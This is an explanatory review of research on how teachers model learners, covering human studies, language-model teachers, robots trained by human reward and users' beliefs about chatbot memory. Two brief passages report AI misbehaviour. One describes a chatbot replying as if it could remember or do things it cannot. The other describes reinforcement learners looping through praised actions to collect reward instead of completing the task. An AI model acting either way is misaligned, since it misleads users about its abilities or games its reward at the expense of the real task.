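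Suppose the start leads to W, worth 2 points, and to X, worth 5. W leads to Z, worth 1, and X leads to Y, worth 5. A learner that can stop anywhere goes to W and then Z, for 3 points. It must not know that the start leads to X, or it would have gone there. It may or may not know that X leads to Y. Telling it that the start leads to X gains it 2 points if it doesn't know that X leads to Y and 7 if it does, which averages 4.5 if the two are equally likely. Telling it only that X leads to Y gains it nothing, because it still can't get to X.

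The rule of thumb scores each connection by adding the points at its two ends. The connection from X to Y scores 10 and the one from the start to X scores only 5, so a teacher who follows the rule reveals the connection from X to Y, which is useless to this learner. But a teacher who reveals the connection from the start to X hasn't necessarily reasoned about this learner. A teacher who ignored the path and assumed that the learner had a 50% chance of knowing each connection would make the same choice.

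The researchers therefore used many networks and compared people's choices with several models. The models included full reasoning, the rule of thumb, teachers who made less use of the learner's path, and puzzle-solvers who looked for valuable connections without thinking about a learner. People's scores formed two clusters, which fits a mixture of higher-scoring teachers who reasoned about the learner and lower-scoring ones who used the rule of thumb. In an early report of this work, *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024) also found that the most effective teachers reasoned about the particular learner.

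Practice changed how people taught, even without feedback on whether their advice had helped. People who practised on networks where the rule of thumb gave good advice came to rely on it more, and then did worse on networks where it gave bad advice. It helped to have teachers mark what the learner might not know, but having them mark the connections attached to the most valuable points encouraged them to use the rule of thumb. Many people can apparently reason about a learner but often avoid the effort unless something prompts them. The same prompt might have helped the teachers with the block machine less, because they would have had to mark possibilities they had never thought of.

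In *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*, Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for taking rules of thumb seriously. They say many theories confuse the function of teaching, which is to help others learn, with how teachers achieve it. A teacher can help a learner without working out what is in the learner's mind.

### Language models as teachers

When Harootonian and colleagues gave the network task to twelve language models, the newest from autumn 2025, most scored about as well as the better human teachers. They also tended to do worse on the same networks as people. Across the 20 networks, seven models' scores correlated with human scores at between 0.76 and 0.89. GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no reliable correlation.

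Most models' scores varied less than people's. This may be partly because each model's thirty "teachers" were separate runs of the same model, which differ less than thirty people do, and because the researchers had turned off most of the randomness in the replies for eight of the models.

The researchers then gave the model the prompts that had changed how people taught. In some runs, the model had to list three connections the learner probably didn't know before it taught on each of 15 practice networks. In others, it had to list three connections attached to the most valuable points. Every run ended with five networks that had no extra prompt and on which the rule of thumb worked badly.

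The models' lists were mostly sensible but did not reliably improve their teaching. Several models taught worse after practising with the prompts, especially the prompt about valuable points, and some did worse even during practice, when they chose what to teach immediately after making the list. Many models were already close to the best possible score, which could explain why they didn't improve but not why they got worse.

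Harootonian and colleagues suggest that making the list may have been just another instruction for the models to follow, with little influence on their next choice. A list may make it easier for people to think about the learner, but a model may not face the same kind of effort. The researchers propose testing this by limiting how much text a model can produce before it answers, to see whether it falls back on simpler rules. A tutoring system that correctly lists what a pupil doesn't know may still fail to use the list when it decides what to teach.

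### Beliefs about how learning works

Teachers can also be wrong about how experience changes a learner. *Does the public know what researchers know?* (2023) surveyed 535 adults in three experiments about how preschoolers learn words. Participants met an imaginary preschooler called Gabriel and answered questions about 11 well-established findings. In one, they saw a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, and had to say which Gabriel would think was the "wug". (Children usually pick the unfamiliar one.)

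The first experiment included 89 undergraduates, 93 other adults without children, 88 parents and 77 speech-language pathologists, who treat language and communication disorders. The table shows how many of these 347 people gave the answer that matches the research.

| Finding about preschoolers | Adults who agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Pointing at an object helps them learn its name | 98 |
| They extend a new word to things of the same kind | 97 |
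| They take a new word to mean a whole object, not a part | 96 |
| They take a new word to mean the object they can't already name | 93 |
| They can use a speaker's gaze to learn the name of a hidden object | 91 |
| They can learn words from overheard speech | 81 |
| They extend a new word to things of the same shape | 68 |
| Looking at a visible object helps them learn its name | 64 |
| They learn words better when the examples are spaced out | 50 |
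| They learn words better in varied contexts | 36 |
| They can work out a word by comparing several ambiguous situations | 26 |

Most adults could predict what a child would take a new word to mean and which social cues would help. They were much worse at predicting the last three findings, which depend on how children remember and combine several experiences. So they had a fairly good idea of which hypotheses a child considers, but a poor idea of how the child revises them with experience.

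Spacing helps because the child starts to forget the word between examples, and the effort of recalling it strengthens the memory. But during the lesson, spacing feels harder and less effective than repeating the word several times in a row. So a teacher who judges a lesson by how easily it goes will tend to choose repetition, even though it is less effective.

Experience with children did little to correct these beliefs. Parents did better than undergraduates on only one finding, that children can learn by comparing ambiguous situations, which 36 per cent of parents and 10 per cent of undergraduates got right. The speech-language pathologists did no better overall than people without their training, and those who worked with young children were less likely than their colleagues to favour spacing.

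In the second experiment, 91 undergraduates also rated how difficult each task would be for Gabriel. On a five-point scale, they gave the memory-based tasks an average of 2.76, compared with 2.49 for the tasks based on social cues and 2.12 for those about what a word means. People who gave wrong answers about the memory-based tasks rated them harder than did people who gave right answers. The survey concludes that people may underestimate some ways of learning because they look difficult.

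However, people gave their ratings just after answering, and someone who has just said that a child can't learn in a certain way will naturally call that way of learning difficult. So the ratings may describe the mistaken belief without explaining it. Another explanation may be that adults are better at judging abilities they can observe directly, such as which words their child says, than abilities they can't, such as how long the child remembers something.

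In the third experiment, 97 undergraduates also said how confident they were. On the memory-based questions, confidence did not differ reliably between those who were right and those who were wrong, so low confidence would not have warned them that they were mistaken. No one in the survey was observed teaching. Someone who thinks Gabriel would learn best from repetition in one sitting may still space out a real child's lessons, because there is only time to practise a few words each evening.

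### Adjusting to the learner

A teacher with a poor model of the learner can improve it by watching what the learner does, but very young teachers don't always try to. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes three-year-olds who claim that another child has learned a game because they taught it. Four- and five-year-olds pay more attention to how well the other child plays. The adults who taught with the block machine had no learner to watch, so they too had to judge their success from the lesson alone.

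Teachers can also question the learner, as people could in *Ask or Tell* while helping a student build a tower of coloured blocks. But teachers can still misjudge a learner they have had plenty of contact with. Aboody and colleagues cite a study in which college students tutored eighth-graders about the circulatory system for up to two hours. The tutors could ask as many questions as they liked, yet they tended to overestimate how much their pupils knew and missed some of their misconceptions. Questions can't reveal a misconception that the teacher never thinks to ask about and the pupil doesn't recognise as one.

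Simulations show how much a teacher with sound assumptions can gain from watching a learner. In *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built artificial teachers that watched a learner move around a simple grid and inferred what it was trying to reach and how far it could see. The teachers then chose a demonstration to help the learner in a more complicated grid, where longer demonstrations carried a larger penalty. A short-sighted learner might need to be shown where everything was, while one with a wider view could find some of it alone.

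Learners did better with these teachers than with teachers that ignored the individual learner, and the benefit grew as the teacher's model became more accurate. But every teacher started with a list of possible goals and fields of view that included the right ones, so it could correct its beliefs just by collecting more observations. If the learner's real goal had been missing from the list, more observations could only have made the teacher surer of a wrong goal or left it undecided between several wrong ones.

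A teacher who is wrong about how a pupil learns from teaching may draw the wrong conclusion from the pupil's behaviour. Suppose a child repeats a new word perfectly after hearing it five times in a row but stumbles when the repetitions come a day apart. A teacher who takes each stumble as a sign that the spacing isn't working will abandon the schedule that would have helped the child remember the word.

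### When the learner knows the teacher is wrong

Learners can sometimes compensate for a teacher's mistake. Bass and colleagues tested this in video calls with 60 children aged six to eight. Each child played an easy picture-matching game and then a hard one, rigged so that every child finished the first and failed the second. A teacher, who was actually a recording, then appeared to look at a display of the child's results. The display was correct for a third of the children, showed both games as finished for another third, and showed neither as finished for the rest. The children knew when the display was wrong but couldn't tell the teacher, who supposedly couldn't hear them because of a technical problem.

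The teacher then offered three new games. She described one as just right for the child, one as possibly not hard enough and one as much too hard. Each match was worth 4 points in the "just right" game, 3 in the easier one and 5 in the harder one.

A sensible child would multiply each game's points by the chance of success. Suppose the child has a 90 per cent chance of making a match in a game that really is too easy, 80 per cent in one at the right level and 30 per cent in one that is too hard. If the teacher has judged the child correctly, the three games are worth 2.7, 3.2 and 1.5 points per attempt, so "just right" is the best choice.

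If the teacher has overestimated the child, the child should choose an easier game than she recommends. The game she calls "just right" may be too hard and worth only 1.2, while the one she calls too easy is at the right level and worth 2.4. If she has underestimated the child, the child should choose a harder game than she recommends, because the "just right" game may be too easy and worth 3.6, while the "much too hard" one is at the right level and worth 4.

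Half of the children the teacher had misjudged first chose the game that this reasoning predicts. When the teacher was accurate, 16 of 20 children chose the "just right" game first. When she had underestimated them, 11 of 20 chose the game she called much too hard. When she had overestimated them, 10 still chose "just right" and 9 chose the easier game. Bass and colleagues also combined each child's first and second choices into a difficulty score, which was reliably lower when the teacher had overestimated the child than when she had been accurate. The score was higher when she had underestimated the child, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

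Many of the children seem to have used the particular mistake the teacher had made about them, so they were probably not just reacting to an unreliable teacher. Before the games, she had named some unfamiliar objects, and the researchers had arranged for her to be right equally often overall in all three groups. The experiment measured only which game the children chose, not whether they learned more as a result. They all then played the same game, whichever one they had picked.

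Even younger children may consider whom a lesson is for. Bass and colleagues describe an earlier study in which preschoolers saw someone demonstrate one function of a toy that had several. The children explored the toy more widely when the demonstration had been for an adult than when it had been for them or another child. They may have reasoned that a teacher would leave out different things when teaching an adult, who knows more.

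Children in the matching game could correct for the teacher's mistake because they saw the wrong score on the screen. Learners at the block machine who thought the blocks had to spell a word saw nothing to show that their teacher had never considered the idea, so they could easily take the teacher's silence about spelling as a sign that they were right.

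## What people assume about machines, and whether explanations help

Parents can remember being children, but people who teach machines have no comparable memories, so they have to rely on their experience of teaching people and on what they see the machine do. Their assumptions are often wrong. One remedy is to explain to them how the machine learns, or to have it show what it has learned so far.

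### Teaching a robot to bake

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reported one of the first experiments on how people teach a reinforcement learner. Eighteen people played a computer game in which a simulated robot called Sophie had to learn to bake a cake. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use them, and the kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Sophie learned by Q-learning.

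Players could send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment. They could mark the message as being about a particular object by clicking on that object as they sent it. According to the instructions, the messages were feedback, and players could not tell Sophie what to do. Sophie's algorithm ignored the choice of object and treated every message as an ordinary reward.

Many players used the object messages to guide what Sophie did next. Fifteen of the 18 praised an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with it, so the praise made sense only as a hint to use it.

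With Q-learning, such a hint can teach Sophie something the player didn't intend. Suppose all of Sophie's Q-values are 0. Sophie has just put down the eggs, and the player gives the empty bowl a reward of 1. The value of putting down the eggs in that situation rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0.

Players also praised more than they punished, with positive rewards making up 69.8 per cent of the total on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly, so they weren't just responding to its progress. Some said they thought it would learn better from praise. Others may have stopped punishing Sophie because it did not visibly react.

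The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. In interviews, players said they had realised that their feedback was working even when nothing changed straight away. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, which fairly describes how Q-learning looks from outside, since the results often show only when the robot starts the task again. Many players also stopped sending object messages after noticing that these had no special effect.

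So people can correct some of their assumptions just by watching. But these players became more generous as training went on, while Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. Some of them also already knew about machine learning, and the players rated their experience with it at 3.7 out of 7 on average. All but one taught Sophie the task, although, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, their strategies greatly affected how long it took.

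### What people would do without a reward button

Sophie's players had to express everything through rewards, but Hilpert and colleagues let people describe any way they would help the two robots in their videos. One robot had to clean up two patches of dirt on a grid of 64 tiles and reach the exit without hitting any vases. The other was a mechanical arm that had to push a box of medication to a target. The videos condensed 10,000 of the cleaning robot's attempts into about a minute and a half, and 100,000 of the arm's training steps into about three minutes.

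Some answers would work with a reward button, such as praising the cleaning robot when it turned towards the dirt. People also suggested corrections and demonstrations. But others wanted to tell the robot facts, such as where the dirt and the vases were. Some wanted to redesign it by adding a sensor, a better gripper or a new program. Others would have changed the task by removing some vases or always putting the medication in the same place. Some would have left the robot alone, either to let it explore or because they thought it had already mastered the task.

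The cleaning robot could not have used such facts. It ran on Q-learning, so it could learn to avoid a vase by bumping into it, but it could not interpret the sentence "there is a vase in the corner".

Hilpert and colleagues describe people as switching between the roles of coach, engineer and designer. They argue that an interface built only for coaching will frustrate a teacher who has decided the robot needs a new sensor. That seems likely, but nobody in the study taught a live robot. Participants were asked "If you could, how would you help the robot", which left them free to imagine any kind of help. They had to answer after each of six videos, which may have pushed them to think of something new. People who have just watched a robot fail thousands of times may also be unusually keen to redesign it. One researcher did most of the sorting of answers into categories, although others reviewed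 the results. The study is better evidence of the range of ideas people have than of how common each one is.

In the same survey, people were also asked what they thought the robots were learning. Before the survey, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025, *Can You See How I Learn?*) interviewed nine other people, whose comments fell into four themes: the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. A teacher might wonder much the same things about a pupil.

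### How mistakes change the teaching

Teachers also respond differently depending on why they think the robot went wrong. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two, the arm added the right ingredient. In the others, it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, spilled the onions or added dishwasher pods.

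Thirty-two people could either rate the robot "good" or "bad" or choose an instruction such as "move forward" or "open gripper". Another 30 typed whatever they liked. Both groups also marked the part of the video their feedback was about.

People who used buttons mostly rated the robot's successes and gave instructions after its mistakes. They also spent longer on their feedback after a mistake. People who typed wrote more after a mistake but didn't spend longer on their feedback. Both groups marked a shorter stretch of video after a mistake, though the evidence for this was weaker among people who typed.

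The dishwasher pods were an exception. People rated this mistake the worst, yet they used the "bad" button more often for it than for the other mistakes. One participant explained that the problem was "more like not knowing a concept", not a fault in the robot's movements, and would be hard to correct with a series of movement instructions. This person chose a signal to fit what they saw as the cause.

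The robot would need to make the same inference to benefit. A learner that treats "bad" as a low reward for the movements in the marked part of the video might pour less often, even when the cup contains lettuce. The typed comments were often just as incomplete. Several people told the robot that it had spilled the onions or that the pods didn't belong in a salad, without saying what it should have done. Others offered encouragement, such as "you'll get it next time", which a simple learner could mistake for praise of the failed attempt.

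These were recordings, so the robot never responded to anyone's advice. The study shows how people first react to different mistakes, but they might change their approach after seeing what a live robot did with their feedback.

### Robots that only appear to learn

A live robot can mislead its teacher too. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people taught or guided robots. For each study, it compared when the robot updated what it had learned with when it would have seemed to the teacher to be updating.

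In a few studies, the robot followed a script and never learned from its teachers, but its gaze and movements made it seem responsive. People still exaggerated their actions and adjusted the timing of their demonstrations for it. The robot in Khan and colleagues' graspability experiment could have misled its teachers in the same way.

Other robots learned only after the teacher had finished. In one study, such a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations. Its teachers cared more about varying their demonstrations than people who taught a robot that stayed put did, although neither robot had learned anything yet. This misleading cue improved the teaching. In another study, people who had to give all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything repeated themselves more than people who could see what it still needed.

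Dallas and colleagues call the review preliminary. They judged how the learning appeared to teachers mainly from what each robot displayed, which is weaker evidence than asking the teachers. But the examples show that more signals do not necessarily give teachers a more accurate picture of the learner.

### Telling teachers when a lesson misses

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) designed a score to measure mental model mismatch, the gap between how a teacher thinks a machine learns and how it really learns. They used the score to give people feedback on their teaching, to tell them directly when they had misjudged a robot.

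Participants taught a virtual robot to play a version of Sudoku with tokens that came in three colours, three shapes and three sizes. No colour, shape or size could appear twice in a row or column. In each round, participants showed the robot three tokens and wrote up to ten words about what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens. For example, three tokens of different colours taught it the concept "unique colours", and three blue tokens taught it "blue". Participants had to discover for themselves how it learned.

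A language model turned each written intention into a list of concepts, and a program compared this list with what the robot had learned. The formula is

mismatch = 1 − (number of concepts both intended and learned) / (number of concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing in a round, the mismatch was 1.

In one of Richter and colleagues' examples, a teacher wants to convey "different shapes and colors" and shows a blue circle, a red circle and a yellow square. The colours all differ, but two of the shapes are the same, so the robot learns only "unique colours". Richter and colleagues give this lesson a score of 0.5, but their formula divides by the number of concepts the robot learned. The robot learned one concept, which the teacher had intended, so the score should be 1 − 1/1 = 0. Dividing by the number of concepts the teacher intended would give 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

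The two calculations catch different mistakes.

| Teacher intends | Robot learns | Score, dividing by concepts learned | Score, dividing by concepts intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| unique colours and unique shapes | unique colours | 0 | 0.5 |
| unique colours | unique colours and unique shapes | 0.5 | 0 |
| large | small | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the number of concepts learned penalizes a teacher for conveying something by accident, but not for failing to convey part of the lesson. Dividing by the number of concepts intended does the opposite. The formula and the example disagree, so it is unclear which version produced the feedback in the experiment.

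Either way, the score measures whether the robot learned what the teacher intended, not whether the teacher understands how it learns. A teacher who wrongly believes that the robot reads the text box might write "unique colours", show three tokens of different colours, and get a perfect score of 0. Another might understand the robot perfectly but click on the wrong token and get a 1. A third might show a random set of tokens to find out what happens, which is a sensible way to learn about the robot but will probably score badly too.

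Over many rounds, teachers who understand the robot should have lower scores, so the average partly indicates what they believe. Richter and colleagues based their feedback on this running average, but it can hide the result of the latest lesson. If a teacher's first nine lessons fail completely and the tenth works perfectly, the average falls only from 1 to 0.9.

### Did the feedback help?

In the experiment, 150 people in three groups of 50 had up to 25 rounds to teach the robot. One group got feedback based on the mismatch score, another was told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round, and the third got neither kind of feedback. All participants wrote down their intentions, and after every fifth round they saw the robot attempt the puzzle.

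Teaching was scored out of 13. The group with feedback on intentions averaged 10.52, the group with feedback on performance 9.54, and the group with no feedback 8.88. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Difference in average score | Effect size (d) |
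|---|---|---|
| Feedback on intentions vs no feedback | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| Feedback on intentions vs feedback on performance | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Feedback on performance vs no feedback | 0.66 | 0.19 |

There is good evidence that feedback on intentions was better than no feedback, but much weaker evidence that it was better than feedback on performance. The difference between the two kinds of feedback only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test, which tests only for an effect in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10, and the results are compatible with anything from a 0.2-point disadvantage for feedback on intentions to a 2.1-point advantage. Feedback on performance was not significantly different from no feedback.

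Even if the advantage is real, it may come from more detailed feedback rather than from attention to the teacher's intentions. The performance feedback was only a yes or no, while the mismatch score could also show that a lesson had partly succeeded. People might have done just as well with a list of what the robot had learned, which they could compare with what they meant to teach.

The feedback did not make people feel they understood the robot better. When people rated the statement that they had a correct mental model of how it learned, the average out of 5 was 2.06 with feedback on intentions, 2.24 with feedback on performance and 2.28 with no feedback. People also found the mismatch score harder to understand than the simpler feedback.

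Richter and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that people's teaching shows improved understanding. In the round after positive feedback, 54 per cent of people given feedback on intentions taught the robot something, compared with 47 per cent of those given feedback on performance. However, people in the performance group could receive positive feedback for a lucky accident, while those in the intentions group received it only if the lesson did what they had planned. Someone who can plan a successful lesson is more likely to give another one, regardless of the feedback.

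People may also have understood more than they thought they did. A better test would show teachers new sets of tokens and ask what the robot would learn from each. If the feedback improved their model of the learner, their predictions should be more accurate, whatever they say about their understanding.

### Robots that show what they expect

Human pupils show how well they are following by nodding, frowning or looking at the wrong page. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) gave Sophie a similar way to show uncertainty. As MacQuarrie (2012) summarises it, Sophie looked at objects before acting, and for longer when it was less certain what to do. People then gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was not.

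Sophie used its gaze to show people an action it was about to take. A robot that learns from demonstrations has fewer chances to show what it knows, because the teacher performs the task. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the robot deals with this by predicting the teacher's next move. When the teacher picks up an object to sort, the robot looks at the bin where it expects the object to go.

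The robot assigns a probability to each possible sorting rule. To predict which bin the teacher will use, it averages the rules' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 to the rule "use the closest bin" and 0.2 to the rule "use the bin with the same shape". The teacher picks up a square object that is closest to bin 1, but the square bin is bin 3. If each rule determines the bin exactly, the robot expects bin 1 with probability 0.8 and looks there. A teacher who was about to use bin 3 can see that the robot hasn't learned the shape rule. If bin 1 had been the square bin, the robot would have looked at it under either rule, and the teacher couldn't have told which rule it favoured.

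In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects from two rings. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and those in the outer ring in the bin with the same shape. Each person taught once without seeing the learner's predictions and once while seeing them. Of the three kinds of learner, one began with no preference between the rules it was considering, one began with a strong preference for the closest bin, and one could not take shape into account.

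| Learner | Effect of predictions on what the learner learned | Effect on the teacher's picture of the learner |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | no detectable change | more accurate for both rings |
| Preference for the closest bin | improved | no clear change |
| Could not use shape | got worse | more accurate for the outer ring |

The predictions improved learning only for the learner that started with a wrong belief that teaching could correct. Teachers saw that it kept choosing the closest bin and showed it more objects from the outer ring. They did the same with the learner that couldn't use shape, but the extra examples were useless. Teachers kept trying until they realised that this learner would never learn. Some of the examples may even have done harm, because a learner that can't use shape has to explain them with some other feature.

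All the participants taught without the predictions first, so practice might have helped them the second time. A smaller experiment gives some evidence against this. Seventeen students taught a real robot that preferred the closest bin, first without gaze and then with it, and nobody told them what the gaze meant. Nine worked out that it was connected with what the robot believed about the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding to show it understood. The robot learned better with gaze only from those nine, although the others had the same practice. But the groups were tiny, and the nine may have been more observant teachers.

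The robot also moved its head faster when it was more confident, but hardly anyone noticed. In the online experiment, varying the speed had no detectable effect on how well people taught. A signal that is clear to its designers can go unnoticed, and people who do notice it may misread it. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback* suggests explaining the gaze to teachers in advance, which would be a simple way to test how much of the problem is interpretation.

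Information about a learner helps most when the teacher doesn't already have it and knows how to use it. This fits the finding that the live preview didn't help people train dogs in the four-tile garden. For the learner that couldn't use shape, teachers could best use the information by deciding to stop teaching.

### What people think chatbots learn

Many people now correct chatbots every day, but there is little direct evidence about what they think a chatbot learns from this. The question is difficult partly because a correction can end up in several places. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes between a model's weights, the conversation it is processing, and the records that a product stores outside the model. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

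Suppose a user tells a chatbot to write dates with the day first. What happens next depends on where that instruction goes.

| Where the correction goes | How it affects later replies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The model processes the correction along with each new message | Until the conversation ends or the correction no longer fits in the text the model can process at once |
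| Stored memory | The product saves a note and can add it to later conversations | Until someone deletes the note |
| The weights | The developer trains the model on data that includes the correction | Until further training changes the model again |

A chatbot that gets the next date right could be using any of these. The user sees the same improvement in each case and can tell them apart only by starting a new conversation. Someone who assumes the chatbot has permanently learned the rule may be surprised to have to teach it again, while someone who assumes it forgets everything may be surprised when an old instruction affects an unrelated task.

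Both assumptions came up in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought ChatGPT remembered things only within one conversation, and others thought it used their conversations as further training data. A third group imagined that it picked out or summarised important points. One of them said it put these in a separate "memory", which is close to how stored memory works. Many said they didn't really know. One participant was an AI researcher who had never used the memory feature.

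These beliefs affected what people did and what they worried about. Some started a new conversation to "reset" the chatbot when it got stuck on a flawed instruction. That works if the instruction is only in the old conversation, but it may fail if the product has saved a note of it. People who thought the model was trained on their conversations worried that other users might see their private information.

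Most of the participants were current or recent students, and the interviews were about privacy, so they provide little evidence about how people would teach a chatbot. Some of the participants who described memory as temporary may have been right, because whether a chatbot stores memories depends on the product, its settings and when the person used it.

Chat logs give broader but less direct evidence. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. They knew that the chatbot had no web access, could not run code and kept nothing from one conversation to the next. In 450 conversations, about 4 per cent, the user asked for something that required an ability the chatbot lacked, such as memory of an earlier session.

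That percentage does not measure how many people misunderstood the chatbot, because a user can have the wrong idea without typing anything that reveals it, and some may have made impossible requests just to see what would happen. The models were also much older than today's. But the logs record what people asked for while doing their own work, which interviews about memory cannot.

O'Brien and colleagues also cite two studies that bear more directly on teaching. In one, people without expertise expected a model to understand and follow a plain description of what they wanted. When it failed, they blamed the model's limits instead of their instructions. In the other, people using a tool that generates programs from examples or descriptions assumed that more information would always improve the result. A teacher who believes this might respond to every mistake with another instruction, even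 when earlier instructions caused the mistake.

The chatbot's replies often did little to correct users' mistaken beliefs. It clearly refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations. In others it gave a qualified answer or replied as if it were doing what the user had asked. A teacher who sees a robot look towards the wrong bin can tell what it would do with the object, but a user has no reason to repeat a lesson next time if a chatbot with no stored memory replies "I'll remember that".

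## Learning algorithms built around human feedback

Designers can also leave teachers as they are and change the learner so that ordinary teaching works on it. To do this, they have to decide what people mean by a reward or a punishment. If they guess wrong, the learner will misinterpret even good teaching.

### Predicting the teacher's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treated feedback as a complete judgement of what the learner has just done. Their system, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), predicts how much feedback each available action would receive and takes the action with the highest prediction. When the trainer gives feedback, TAMER moves its prediction for that action part of the way towards the feedback. In a task small enough to list every state, a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 does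 the same calculation, except that TAMER changes nothing when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped watching.

TAMER can usually explore without making random moves. If a trainer keeps punishing a wrong action, the feedback TAMER predicts for that action eventually falls below what it predicts for some other action, and it tries that one instead.

In fast tasks, people respond too late to judge each action separately, so TAMER divides their feedback among recent actions. Suppose a simulated car acts every 0.15 seconds and the program treats a person's response time as equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

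TAMER learned to play Tetris quickly from human feedback, but could not go far beyond what its trainers knew. Nine people trained it, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. The other learning programs that Knox and Stone list had cleared five or none at that point, though some of them cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve it further.

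TAMER relies on the trainer to think ahead. A trainer who praises a Tetris move has supposedly considered the trouble it might cause later, so the program doesn't have to predict it. This fails when the trainer can't foresee the consequences. It also fails if people change how much they praise the same action, which Knox and Stone suspected they do, since trainers may expect more of a learner as it improves.

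### How far ahead to look

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tested whether a program that learns from human feedback could also plan ahead. They used recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained TAMER to drive a car out of a valley. They built a model of each person's feedback and had another program maximize the predicted reward with various discount factors, which set how much future reward counts. With a discount factor of 1, the car failed to get out under all 19 models, and with 0.99 it failed under 18. The program still collected more predicted reward than it did with a discount factor of 0, and the cars that Knox and Stone watched were driving in circles.

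Those people had trained a short-sighted learner and might have taught a far-sighted one differently, so Knox and Stone had 42 new people train a robot to cross a maze of 30 tiles. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors. Success still fell as the discount factor rose. Feedback from 35 of the people contained at least one positive reward cycle, which would have trapped a learner with a discount factor of 1.

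Some trainers did adapt. With a discount factor of 0, everyone gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and above most people gave more punishment. Ho and colleagues' participants, by contrast, kept rewarding the steps that their dogs were exploiting. Even so, half of the people who mostly punished still created a cycle.

TAMER avoids these loops because it never adds up the rewards along a route. But it learns what to do in each place without learning the goal of the task, so the trainer has to teach every step.

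Learners have less reason to repeat a loop if the task never ends, which helps to explain why Knox and Stone's trainers could teach far-sighted learners in a continuing task. A robot that reached the goal returned to the start and could go on earning rewards. The dog in the earlier example earns 0.5 for stepping from A to B and 1 for going home. If it also starts again each time it gets home, and the discount factor is 0.9, walking back and forth is still worth about 2.63, but going home again and again is worth (0.5 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 7.37. A loop is now better only if it earns more than repeating the whole task.

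With this change, people trained robots about equally well at every discount factor below 1, but the far-sighted robots learned more. Of the 19 successful robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten starting tiles that Knox and Stone chose outside the best route. When Knox and Stone blocked the best route, nine of the 19 found a way around, but none of the robots with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

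This worked because the maze was tiny, and the robot could recalculate the value of every tile 40 times between steps. Knox and Stone also tried a robot that planned only from its current position, as a learner in a large task would have to. It took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, up from 70. Places it had never considered kept a value of zero, and since people's feedback was mostly positive, familiar places looked better. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learners for practical use and left far-sighted ones to further research.

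### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Policy shaping treats feedback as evidence that an action is right or wrong, much as an action-signaling learner does. It assumes that each piece of feedback is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of times the teacher has approved of an action minus the number of times they have criticized it, then

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

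With C = 0.7, one approval gives a probability of 0.7 and two give 0.84. The learner can combine this probability with its own experience. Suppose its experience of a game leads it to go left 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent. If the teacher has twice approved of going right and has said nothing about going left, the learner multiplies 0.4 by 0.84 and 0.6 by 0.5, rescales the products to add up to 1, and goes right 53 per cent of the time.

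Feedback therefore never enters the sum of rewards that the learner maximizes, so the learner can't increase that sum by repeating a loop of praised actions. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A learner then played 1,000 games using the game's own points and one person's feedback.

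On average, people gave no feedback on 30 per cent of the actions. To find out what this silence meant, the researchers showed everyone the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked new. They told half the people that Pac-Man would now treat silence as a sign that it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would treat silence as a sign that it could have done better. The table shows the learner's average score on two boards.

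| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
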